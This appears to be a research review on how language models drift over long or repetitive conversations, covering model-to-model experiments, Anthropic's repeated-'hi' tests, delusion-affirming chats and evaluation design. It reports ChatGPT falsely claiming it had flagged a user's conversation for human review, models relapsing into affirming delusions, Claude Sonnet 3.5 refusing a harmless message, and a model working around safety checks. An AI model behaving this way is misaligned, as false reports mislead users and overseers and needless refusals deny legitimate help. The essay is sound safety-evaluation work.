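The main analysis measures distances between final replies and doesn't give the share of debates that reached an attractor state. Its separation score for a model $A$ is

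$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

where $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of $A$'s final replies from their own center, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between a final reply by $A$ and one by $B$. The scores run from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paper treats any value above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region.

However, the score can't fall below 1, because

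$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two centers. If two models' final replies had exactly the same distribution, both models would score 2. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence for model-specific regions than the scores are.

The regions are also broad. If a model's debates were converging on a single end state, debates on different topics should have become more alike. By the final turn, the spread between them had fallen to 60% of its starting value for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 63% for GPT-4o mini and 87% for Qwen 3.5. It had grown for the other five models in this analysis, including Claude Haiku and Grok, so their debates were not converging even though each model had a recognizable manner.

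A judge model scored the replies for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Its partners commented on the conversation more when debating Haiku than when debating copies of themselves.

Models generally influenced each other's replies. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than the replies each gave when debating a copy of itself. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't move closer at all.

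The influence was often lopsided. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partners' usual end points, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter. Some of this movement would appear even without influence, because a chance deviation in the baseline debate would usually not recur in the next one. Still, the results suggest that where a model drifts depends partly on its partner, which limits what a conversation between two copies of a model can reveal about how it would drift with a person.

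### New words, similar meanings

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations, usually among three copies of the same model. The models had no topic, task or reward, and each could see recent messages and retrieve older ones from long-term memory. The longest runs, three for each of five models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, lasted 1,000 rounds.

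They define semantic collapse as a narrowing range of meaning within a conversation and little difference in meaning between separate conversations. To measure it, they divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and computed an embedding of each block. They measured each block's distance from the start of the conversation with the formula Luo and Laban use for drift, and compared separate conversations in the same way, block by block. They measured variety of wording by counting the different words used so far.

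The number of words kept growing, while the distance from the start rose early and then leveled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. To put that figure in context, Kong and colleagues compared models with people in six Reddit discussions, matched for topic and amount of text. The human discussions moved 0.14 farther from where they began, on the same kind of scale.

The growing vocabulary is weaker evidence of variety than it seems, because a running count of different words can never fall. Picking words at random with the same overall frequencies would have produced 3,382 different words by round 500, and the models produced 3,572. The gap widened later, and in the last 200 rounds the models introduced new words at about twice the rate expected by chance.

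A steady distance from the start doesn't prove that the range of meanings shrank either, because a conversation could keep changing while staying equally far from its first block. A separate measure, the Vendi Score, estimates how many distinct meanings a stretch of text contains relative to its number of passages. It fell by only 0.02 between the early and late parts of the conversations (95% interval 0.003 to 0.038). The human discussions scored 0.31 higher than the models' conversations.

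Most of the lack of variety therefore seems to have been there from early on. That is a limitation of the models, but only the small later decline would count as drift.

The conversations also ended differently depending on the model. A classifier trained on shorter runs could still identify which model was writing, giving the correct model an average probability of 97% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 99% for Claude Sonnet 5. This agrees with the finding in *Attractor States* that each model has its own manner.

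### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. Six changed the settings or the context:

- the temperature
- the maximum length of a reply
- a sampling method that avoids earlier text
- removal of the long-term memory
- a memory that favors varied material
- new prompts and personas, including an explicit request for diversity

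The other seven made larger changes:

- mixing different models
- using versions with weaker safety training
- reducing sycophancy (excessive agreement with the other speaker)
- training a model to give diverse replies
- changing the number of speakers
- using other software to run the conversation
- inserting random material every 30 rounds

None of them reliably restored variety while keeping the text coherent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This drop probably occurred because the text became so random that the embedding model represents all of it similarly, not because Phi-4 kept returning to one idea. Training for diversity made separate conversations differ more from each other, but only because each one degenerated into its own repeated nonsense.

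Some failed attempts to stop the drift help narrow down its cause. A method that cut one measure of sycophancy by 58% didn't help, which suggests that the copies weren't just agreeing with each other. Weaker safety training made no reliable difference. A single model continuing alone showed the same early movement and later leveling off, so the drift doesn't require a partner.

Removing the long-term memory from GPT-4-mini reduced variety, both within and between conversations. This suggests that the accumulation of old text is not the main cause of the narrowing. A record of the past may help a model avoid repeating itself.

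The random insertions resemble the interruptions that could distinguish between the theories of drift. They made GPT-4-mini's distance from the start fluctuate without a lasting increase, which fits Dongre and colleagues' idea of a restoring force. But the result comes from three runs of one model, and under almost any theory, a reply to random text might briefly move away from the old subject.

Kong and colleagues propose that the models' own text reinforces the narrowing. They replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B and found that its induction heads raised the probability of repeating earlier text. This effect grew modestly as the conversations went on. They also found that words rare at the start tended to disappear, while common ones remained. Some of this would happen in any text, since a word used once in the opening is unlikely to appear in most later passages.

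The thirteen failures don't rule out a modest improvement, because most conditions had only three runs per model and Kong and colleagues used a strict threshold to allow for the many comparisons. When they checked with six runs, the uncertainty in the difference between conversations fell by about half.

### Claude talking to Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers conversations between two copies of the same Claude model. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, which began with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context." The table lists the characteristic topics and endings from the card and, where the card gives it, the share of conversations.

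| Model | Characteristic topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Ecstatic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emojis (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emojis (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

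Mythos Preview most often opened by describing its curiosity about its own experience and asking the other copy for an unrehearsed answer about how it felt. Some conversations began with a small task or question the models had invented, but this structure faded within a few turns. The models then either signaled they wanted to stop or drifted into loops with no obvious purpose.

One conversation shows the whole sequence. The two copies discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet about it together and began to say goodbye. One sent a handshake emoji and said it would not answer another symbol, but it still replied with a turtle emoji after the other thanked it.

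The test itself probably caused part of this loop. Each conversation continued for 30 turns even if the models had already said goodbye, so they had to keep answering each other's farewells. A person would normally have closed the window, but the models had no way to end the conversation, as Mythos Preview complained. The fading of the invented tasks is stronger evidence of drift, because nothing in the set-up prevented the models from continuing them or starting new ones.

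Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself both in Anthropic's open-ended conversations and in the debates in *Attractor States*, where it had a topic and a position to defend. This suggests that the model's tendency to do so doesn't depend on one particular prompt.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known example of this behavior comes from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, opens with a sample of the text, which is about gratitude, recognition and being and ends in a row of spiral emojis. The interviewer compares the pattern to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. According to *Attractor States*, Anthropic originally reported that more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols.

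*Attractor States* also cites an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which each copy responds to the other's positive tone with a slightly more positive one. If every reply were 5% warmer than the one before, the thirtieth would be about four times as warm as the opening message. A bias too small to notice in one reply could therefore dominate a long exchange.

The pattern appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Average emoji use fell from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview. So connecting two language models does not inevitably produce mystical content. Repetition continued in later models, with Opus 4.6's conversations mostly ending in exchanges of single emojis and Mythos Preview's in circular discussion.

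It isn't clear whether this continues in newer models. The tables of contents in Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) list no section on self-interactions. The most recent evidence about a newer Claude model may be Kong and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 5, which measured the variety of the model's text but didn't record whether it ended in emojis or goodbyes.

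### From a second model to a repetitive person

These experiments suggest that chat models left without a task tend toward a limited range of material, which differs between models and doesn't broaden much with more time. The same may not happen when a person sends the same message over and over. That person also supplies nothing new, but the two situations differ in several ways.

In Alexander's explanation, warmth grows between two copies of a model because each copy answers a warmer message than the last. If a person instead keeps sending the same neutral message, a model that answers 5% more warmly than the message it receives will stay 5% warmer. The model could still build on its own earlier replies, as Claude Mythos Preview seems to do when someone keeps sending "hi", but then the growth has one source instead of two. Kong and colleagues' single-model runs are closer to this repeated-message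 case than their group conversations are, though no user message interrupted them.

The models may also respond to their partner being a model. Mythos Preview's typical opening mentioned that two AI models were talking, which naturally leads to questions about experience and consciousness. A person pasting in one invoice after another doesn't invite such questions. A model may notice that its partner is a model even without being told. In another test in the same system card, Anthropic found that more capable Claude models were better at distinguishing messages written by people from imitations written by models.

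Most monotonous work also has a clear next step, which the open-ended conversations lacked by design. The debates were closer to ordinary use because they had a subject, and most models' debates didn't converge on one end state. But they lasted only 20 turns, so a later change remains possible.

None of these experiments tested whether the models became more likely to answer harmful requests. Researchers could test this with Ding and colleagues' snapshot-then-probe method, using a harmful request as the probe at several points in such a conversation.

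An experiment could isolate the partner's effect just as easily by replacing one of the two models with a script that always sends the same message. The control would use varied messages of the same length, written by people. This comparison would address part of the question Kong and colleagues leave open about how people would affect the narrowing.

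## Reports from released models and real users

Anthropic ran a similar test for its April 2026 system card, studying how Claude Mythos Preview responds to a user who sends nothing but "hi", though without a control conversation. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, so this was a developer's test rather than ordinary use. Reports from real users describe longer conversations with more serious consequences, but few of those conversations were repetitive.

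### A user who only says "hi"

Earlier Claude models reacted to the repeated "hi" in very different ways. Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding if the user kept going, and then replied "[No response]". Claude Opus 3 dwelt on the meditative rhythm of the exchange and invited the user to move on whenever they were ready. Claude Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number as the count of "hi"s rose, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Each model was tried only once, so a second trial of the same model might have gone differently.

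Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic tested this way at scale, and its conversations followed a fairly consistent course. For about seven turns, it commented on the repetition and seemed unsure what the user wanted. It then chose something to fill its replies, such as stories, fun facts or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Many conversations built to a climax at a round number. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi".

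In one conversation, the model told a story about 11 animals from a land called Hi-topia who set out to confront the villain "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". In another, every "hi" added a floor to a tower that rose past Mars and Saturn. The model then switched to describing a garden through 36 mornings, evenings and nights, ending each reply with "Still here" and a heart. A third conversation had a schedule, with a haiku planned for turn 15, a screenplay for turn 20 and a "Transcendence" ceremony for turn 50. The ceremony came one turn early, and the replies after it became shorter and quieter.

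The stories probably begin because the messages repeat or because they contain nothing to respond to. Length can't explain them, since after seven turns the context holds only seven copies of a two-letter word and a few replies, which is less text than many ordinary conversations contain. A control could use seven different but equally empty messages, such as "hello", "hey" and "ok". If the model still told stories, the lack of a task would matter more than the repetition.

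The cause of the stories' later growth is harder to identify. The user's messages never changed, so all the new material came from the model. It often announced its milestones in advance, so some of the later replies may have followed a plan already in the context. Replacing the earlier replies with placeholders, as Huang and colleagues did in their experiments, would remove the plan but keep the number of "hi"s the same.

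Here the replies grew more elaborate for dozens of turns and then contracted, which the formulas for drift don't predict. In Dongre and colleagues' model, drift rises early and levels off. The idea that the assistant is an unfinished character fits the stories better, but it would fit Claude Sonnet 3.5's refusal to continue just as well.

### Degenerate text, persona change or neither

In the first seven turns, the model points out the repetition and asks what the user wants, as an assistant should. These turns contain no degenerate text or persona change.

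Anthropic describes each conversation as creative and unique, so the stories aren't degenerate text either. Some had repetitive parts, such as the fixed ending in the garden. This resembles the soft loops in Lazaridis and colleagues' long lists, except that the stories' content kept changing.

Whether the stories involve a persona change depends on what the model would say outside them. The model sometimes urged the user to continue ("Say it. I'm ready.") and sometimes tried to get a different message by describing how enthusiastically it would respond to one. It could have taken on the character of a performer coaxing an audience, or it could have been putting on a performance while keeping its usual assistant persona. Anthropic reports no probe questions that would settle this. Asking "Are we friends?" at turn 80, in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded, would be more informative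 than asking "Who are you?", which produced almost no drift in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions.

The single emojis at the end count as degenerate text if they continue, because they are repetitive and nearly empty. However, "hi" is also a good answer to "hi". Asking the model something else would better test whether it is stuck. If it answered a question about tax law normally after 30 emojis, the short replies would be a sensible response to messages with almost no content. If it sent another emoji instead, it would be in something like a repetition loop.

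Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused a harmless message when it wrote "[No response]". A chat model has to write something each turn, so a bracketed note was as close as it could get to silence. In a real task this would be a failure, though not a safety lapse. Hadeliya and colleagues found a similar failure in GPT-4.1-nano, which refused more often after long stretches of random text.

None of this shows whether the conversations weakened refusals. Anthropic doesn't report the number of conversations, a measure of safety or a failure rate for this test. The examples also come from a chapter of staff impressions, which uses striking, revealing or amusing outputs to convey the model's character, so an uneventful conversation was unlikely to appear there. Mythos Preview wrote several of the story summaries itself, which could account for some of their drama.

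Anthropic doesn't seem to have made the repeated "hi" test a regular part of its cards. The tables of contents in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Claude Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) don't list it. It is therefore unclear whether newer models still tell stories or do something new, as each Claude model in the earlier trials did.

### Boredom and loneliness

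Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 3.5 as irritated and Mythos Preview as choosing a "self-entertainment strategy". It notes that the stories often touch on loneliness or a wish to be heard, and that they feature mysterious figures who seem to represent the user, the model or both. These descriptions could be read as signs that the repetition bored the model or made it lonely.

The text alone can't support that conclusion. Most writers would assume that someone who says "hi" a hundred times without explaining why is lonely, so a model that continues the text plausibly would write about loneliness whatever its internal state. A model that had learned how people write about tedium would also produce irritated or playful replies.

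Internal measurements would be better evidence, though still not proof of feeling. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal representations of emotion concepts for the welfare assessment in the same card, but it reports no such measurements for the "hi" conversations. Comparing these representations at turns 5, 50 and 150 would show whether anything resembling boredom builds up, or whether the model represents loneliness only while writing about a lonely character.

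There is some indirect evidence from real use. According to Anthropic, when Claude Mythos 5.1 expresses negative emotions in deployment, it is almost always because a task has failed. Real use presumably includes a lot of repetitive work, so if tedium had a strong effect, it should have appeared as a cause too. But Mythos 5.1 is a later model, and few people would send it the same word a hundred times.

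### A million words with ChatGPT

A conversation can stay on one theme for weeks without being repetitive. In May 2025, ChatGPT user Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversations that convinced him he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT also told him that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analyzed the transcripts, which contain over a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

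Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so OpenAI could have detected the problem automatically. But the flags alone aren't evidence of drift, because ChatGPT might have written equally bad replies on the first day. They would be evidence only if they became more frequent over the month in response to comparable messages from Brooks.

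The most clear-cut failure came at the end, after Brooks had realized that the story was false and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and when Brooks doubted this, it added that it had manually triggered a moderation flag. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". These claims were all false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether automatic flags exist.

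These replies look like a model building on its own earlier mistakes, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But the first false promise might have been unrelated to the long history. Adler describes another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, so the model may have misrepresented its abilities in many kinds of conversation. Sending Brooks's request to the same model in a new chat would show whether a month of history made the false promise more likely.

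Brooks's conversations differ from the "hi" test in almost every way relevant to identifying a cause. The claims kept changing within a single theme. Besides the internet weaknesses, ChatGPT encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. New claims increased what was at stake, and Brooks's replies gave the model new material. By word count such a conversation isn't monotonous, though an embedding model might place many of its turns close together because they share a subject.

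In both cases, the model's story became more and more ambitious. This happened in the "hi" test even though the user neither believed nor encouraged the story, so escalation doesn't require an enthusiastic user. The harm differed because of what the stories were about and how the users took them. No one is likely to act on a story about Hi-topia, but Brooks had reason to think he was reporting real security flaws.

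ChatGPT also probably read only part of the transcripts at any time. A million words is well over a million tokens, about ten times the length of the longest contexts in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Its stored memories of earlier conversations could have carried the theme forward without the original text. Repeated exposure to the same beliefs may therefore have mattered more than a single very long context.

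Researchers also can't separate the model's behavior from the person's circumstances in a single case. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) notes that documented cases of AI-associated delusions involve people with psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation or disrupted sleep, but also people with no psychiatric history. The delusions tend to involve a special revelation, a belief that the AI is sentient, or a romantic attachment to it, and in many of them the chatbot becomes part of the belief. A user with such a belief will send different messages from a skeptical user, so their conversations will diverge for reasons that have little to do with length.

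If Brooks's conversations resembled the chat logs Johnson and Huo analyzed, ChatGPT's earlier replies would have mattered more than the number of messages.

### Corrections that wear off

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, studied the same problem by having Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model talk with simulated users who made increasingly delusional claims. When Luthra showed a model the claims it had affirmed, without the rest of the conversation, the model criticized them correctly, so it hadn't affirmed them out of ignorance.

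Luthra then tried three ways to correct the models during a conversation: telling them at turn 4 to be honest, telling them that their engagement had made the user more confident, and having them assess their own behavior. All three led the models to push back explicitly. But once the simulated user returned to the original subject, the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns.

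Luthra favors the explanation that the model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, though he didn't test it. This would fit the Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, in which one critical reply can't cancel out many agreeable ones. The relapse also fits a restoring force like the one Dongre and colleagues propose, since the correction's effect faded over the following turns.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models mostly followed the latest message, replying honestly when asked for honesty and excitedly when an excited user renewed the claim. *The Assistant Axis* found that the latest message explained much of where a model's next reply fell. Models did criticize the claims in isolation, but this counts against the explanation only if the isolated claims resembled the messages in the conversation. A model may assess a bare claim but encourage a user who presents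 the same claim after having "finally worked it out." One could test this by sending a fresh copy of the model the exact message the user sent after the correction. If the fresh copy also affirmed the claim, the history wouldn't be needed to explain the relapse.

Replacing the models' earlier agreeable replies with placeholders would more directly test the preferred explanation, that the models copy their own replies. If they still criticized the claims without those replies in the context, copying would be the likely cause of their agreement. Keeping the agreeable replies and making the user's messages neutral would test whether the user's messages were the cause instead.

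Luthra also tested whether certain features of the user made agreement more likely. Stating that the user was senior in their field had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional and existential content. Both results come from small samples of one model, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In six more conversations, the user was an AI agent, and the model was more critical of both the claims and the agent. If that result replicates, tests with simulated users could underestimate the problem whenever the model detects that it isn't talking to a person.

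Most of the corrections were tried on a single model. Luthra names that model as Claude Haiku 5.5 in the summary but lists Haiku 4.5 among those that relapsed. Still, the first correction came at turn 4 and wore off within a few turns, so the relapse did not require a long or monotonous context.

Other models have moved in the opposite direction. In a study reported by 404 Media, researchers simulated users with signs of delusion. The safer chatbots, the newest GPT model and Claude, became more cautious as the conversations went on. Grok and Gemini did worst on safety. Growing caution is also drift, but a desirable kind. A longer conversation gives the model more evidence that something is wrong, and some models seem to use that evidence better than others.

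### What developers have said about long conversations

The plainest statement on drift from a developer is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which says that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give the number of a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but might give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period.

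OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists, because the company had access to real conversations and little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. It is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI doesn't mention repetition, gives no rates, doesn't say how many messages it takes for the problem to appear, and doesn't compare the long conversations with others of the same length. Someone who talks about suicide for hours may also change what they ask for, so the content may change along with the length.

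Since then, OpenAI has mainly reported improvements. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, it said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. It also said that the share of suitable responses in suicide-related cases had risen from 77% to 91%. The 95% and 91% figures presumably come from different test sets, so they don't show that long conversations had become safer than short ones.

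The meaning of the 95% figure also depends on whether OpenAI counted conversations or replies. It would be a strong result if 95% of conversations contained no bad replies. But if 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one. Showing whether the degradation had stopped would require comparing early and late replies to equally difficult messages.

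OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update from May 2026. In tests with a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These improvements are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% relative improvement could raise the rate of safe responses from 40% to 60%, leaving many failures, or from 60% to 90%, leaving few.

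These tests also seem to measure a different problem from the one in the August statement. In the test conversations, earlier messages change the meaning of a later request that looks harmless on its own. A model fails if it ignores those messages and answers as it would in a fresh chat, whereas in drift the earlier messages change the answer when they shouldn't. A model could get better at noticing warning signs and still refuse less reliably after hundreds of unrelated messages, so the May figures don't show that the degradation had shrunk.

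The update added safety summaries, short notes about worrying content that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says that it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. For affected users, a new chat no longer starts completely clean, which should make it harder to escape a safeguard by opening one. As a result, a new conversation in the product may also not be a true baseline for measuring drift.

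Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. If so, OpenAI's August admission deserves more weight than the later improvements, which the company measured with its own tests.

Anthropic reports results for multi-turn conversations in its system cards, but the summaries compare one model with another rather than early turns with late ones. For example, Claude Opus 5 performed in line with Opus 4.8. The result would be the same if both models weakened equally over a conversation.

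The cards also show that the product can behave differently from the model alone. Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's chat app, where the developer's instructions include safety guidance, than through the API (the interface for software) without those instructions. Researchers usually test only through the API, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in both the chat interface and the API. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, which is only 14 for each combination of model and interface if they were evenly divided. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation.

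This difference matters for long conversations because the effect of safety instructions may weaken over time, as it does for persona instructions. A chat app could then be safer than the API at turn 1 but lose some of that advantage by turn 200. The app could also drift less than the API if it shortens the history or repeats the instructions.

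## How safety evaluations could sample long and repetitive conversations

Anthropic's published safety tests use single messages and conversations in which a simulated user pushes for something harmful. Apart from the repeated "hi" test, none seems designed to be monotonous. A test that separates the effects of repetition from those of length is fairly simple to design, but it is harder to pay for, and harder still to keep the model from recognizing as a test.

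### What developers test now

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports single-turn tests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones.

For the multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a user's persona, goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A new set of tests on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Some requests look like routine work, such as classifying posts or editing text, but the user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. In a test of monotony, the work would have to stay harmless throughout.

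Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and Anthropic lists maintaining a safety judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement. The user's arguments also changed during these conversations, so this doesn't show that length was the cause. Anthropic doesn't say how many turns the conversations had.

Comparing single-turn with multi-turn scores doesn't show whether a model's behavior drifts during a conversation. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos 5 gave harmless replies to 99.67% of single messages but behaved appropriately in only 54% of conversations. The tests used different cases and grading rules, and one bad reply was enough to fail a whole conversation. A model with a constant 97% chance of a good reply would get through 20 replies without a failure only 54% of the time. The 54% score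 also had a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, about what one would expect from 50 conversations.

A change in grading can shift scores as much as any plausible drift. Claude Mythos Preview scored 94% on the multi-turn suicide and self-harm test in Anthropic's April card and 70% in the June card, after Anthropic updated the test. A study of drift should therefore grade its fresh and long conversations together, using the same rules.

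Some security tests run much longer. To test Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic built an automated attacker that could continue for up to 400 turns and rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. But the attacker keeps changing its approach, so these conversations aren't monotonous.

### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one model investigates another. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on a mostly handwritten list of about 2,100 scenarios. The investigator was either Claude Mythos 5 or a version of it without safeguards. It could write the user's messages and the developer's instructions, simulate tool results, insert replies that the tested model never wrote, and rewind or restart the conversation. A judge model then scored each transcript on several dozen traits.

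A session can contain dozens of separate conversations, so a long session isn't necessarily a long conversation. Anthropic lists very long runs among the audit's blind spots. The audit simulates the compression of old context but covers long runs less thoroughly than short ones.

Anthropic has also released two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom. Petri works much like the in-house audit, with an investigator, a tested model and a judge. To test a new situation, a user describes it in a few sentences, and the investigator improvises the rest. Bloom starts from a description of one behavior, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often the behavior occurs.

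Either tool could help to study monotonous conversations, but an investigator that improvises in search of surprising behavior is unlikely to send the same request 200 times. If it rephrases the request each time, it removes the repetition that the test is meant to study. It would be safer to have a model write the tasks and a simple program send the messages.

### Crossing length with repetition

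To separate the possible causes, an experiment could vary four features of the history that comes before a probe question:

- **Length:** 20 or 200 rounds, each with one user message and one reply.
- **Repetition by the user:** identical messages, the same task with new details, or unrelated messages.
- **Repetition by the model:** nearly identical replies or varied ones.
- **Topic:** for example, product reviews, invoices or greetings.

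The combinations make 36 kinds of history, and a conversation with no history is the baseline. The unrelated messages control for length, so they should be as harmless as the repeated ones and have the same number of tokens.

Evaluations need to test repetition by the user and repetition by the model separately, because either can occur alone. Suppose 200 different questions with identical answers changed the reply to the probe question, but 200 identical requests for a joke, each answered with a new joke, did not. The model's own repetition would be the likely cause of the change.

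Evaluators should ask the same probe questions after every conversation history, each in a separate copy of the conversation that is then discarded, as in Ding and colleagues' coding study. One probe should be a harmful request, and another should be a harmless request that sounds harmful. A third should be a simple factual question, to detect degenerate text that might otherwise be mistaken for a refusal.

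A full experiment would also produce false alarms. If the researchers compared each of the 36 histories with the baseline at the usual 5% significance level, they could expect about two apparent effects even if none of the histories affected the model's behavior. They should therefore choose one main comparison in advance, and the most useful would be between repeated and unrelated messages at 200 rounds.

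### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model to label product reviews and then makes a harmful request. The table shows invented results for five of the conditions, with 600 separate conversations in each. The last column gives a 95% range for the true rate.

| History before the harmful request | Conversations | Harmful replies | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0 | 0% | up to 0.5% |
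| 20 rounds, unrelated messages | 600 | 0 | 0% | up to 0.5% |
| 20 rounds, reviews | 600 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0–0.9% |
| 200 rounds, unrelated messages | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.4–2.2% |
| 200 rounds, reviews | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 1.8–4.7% |

At 200 rounds, the rate was two percentage points higher with the reviews than with unrelated messages of the same length. The 95% range for this difference is about 0.4 to 3.6 points, so repetition probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain. The increase from 0% to 1% with unrelated messages is the estimated effect of length.

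Zero failures doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The largest rate $p$ that would still produce no failures in $n$ independent trials 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 600 trials, this upper bound is 0.5%. For the 160 conversations in Anthropic's influence test, it would be about 1.9% if the model passed them all. For a single scenario with ten conversations, an exact calculation gives 26%, so the model could pass all ten and still fail often in that scenario.

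Comparing rates between two conditions takes more conversations than ruling out a high rate in one. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 1% to 3%, a study needs about 770 conversations in each condition. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 in each.

Researchers could save money by asking several probe questions in copies of the same conversation. But these answers share a history, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ probes share each conversation and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ answers carry about as much information as

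$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten probes in each of 60 conversations and a correlation of 0.2, the 600 answers are worth only about 214.

Even a large test can miss very rare behavior. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A test would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of catching at least one case of a behavior that occurs in 0.01% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to measure well.

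### What long conversations cost

The model normally reads the whole conversation again before each reply, so the cost grows much faster than the length. If a user sends 200 reviews of 100 tokens each and the model replies with one-word labels, the total number of tokens read is about

$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 100 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} \approx 2 \text{ million}$$

The same reviews would total 20,000 tokens if sent as 200 separate prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the long conversation costs about $16 and the separate prompts about $0.16. Doubling the conversation to 400 rounds would roughly quadruple its cost, to $64.

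In the worked example, each 200-round condition would cost about $9,600, compared with about $100 for each 20-round condition. Caching the earlier text would reduce the cost of the long conversations. If the developer charged a tenth of the normal price for cached text, 600 conversations of 200 rounds would cost roughly $1,050, or about $1.75 each.

The cheapest option is to write the whole history in advance and send it once, with the probe question at the end. The model then reads about 20,000 tokens per trial. All five conditions in the example would cost a little over $200, not counting the replies or the grading.

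### Live conversations and written histories

With a prewritten conversation history, researchers can decide how repetitive the model's replies are, give several models the same text, and change one feature at a time. In a live conversation, the tested model writes its own replies, so two models can end up with very different histories after the same 200 user messages.

A conversation history that a model did not write may not affect it the way its own words would. Anthropic uses real internal sessions only sparingly in its audits, partly because a transcript from one model differs from what a newer model would write. The history should also be split into actual conversation turns, since the many-shot experiments suggest that a pasted block of text can have much less effect.

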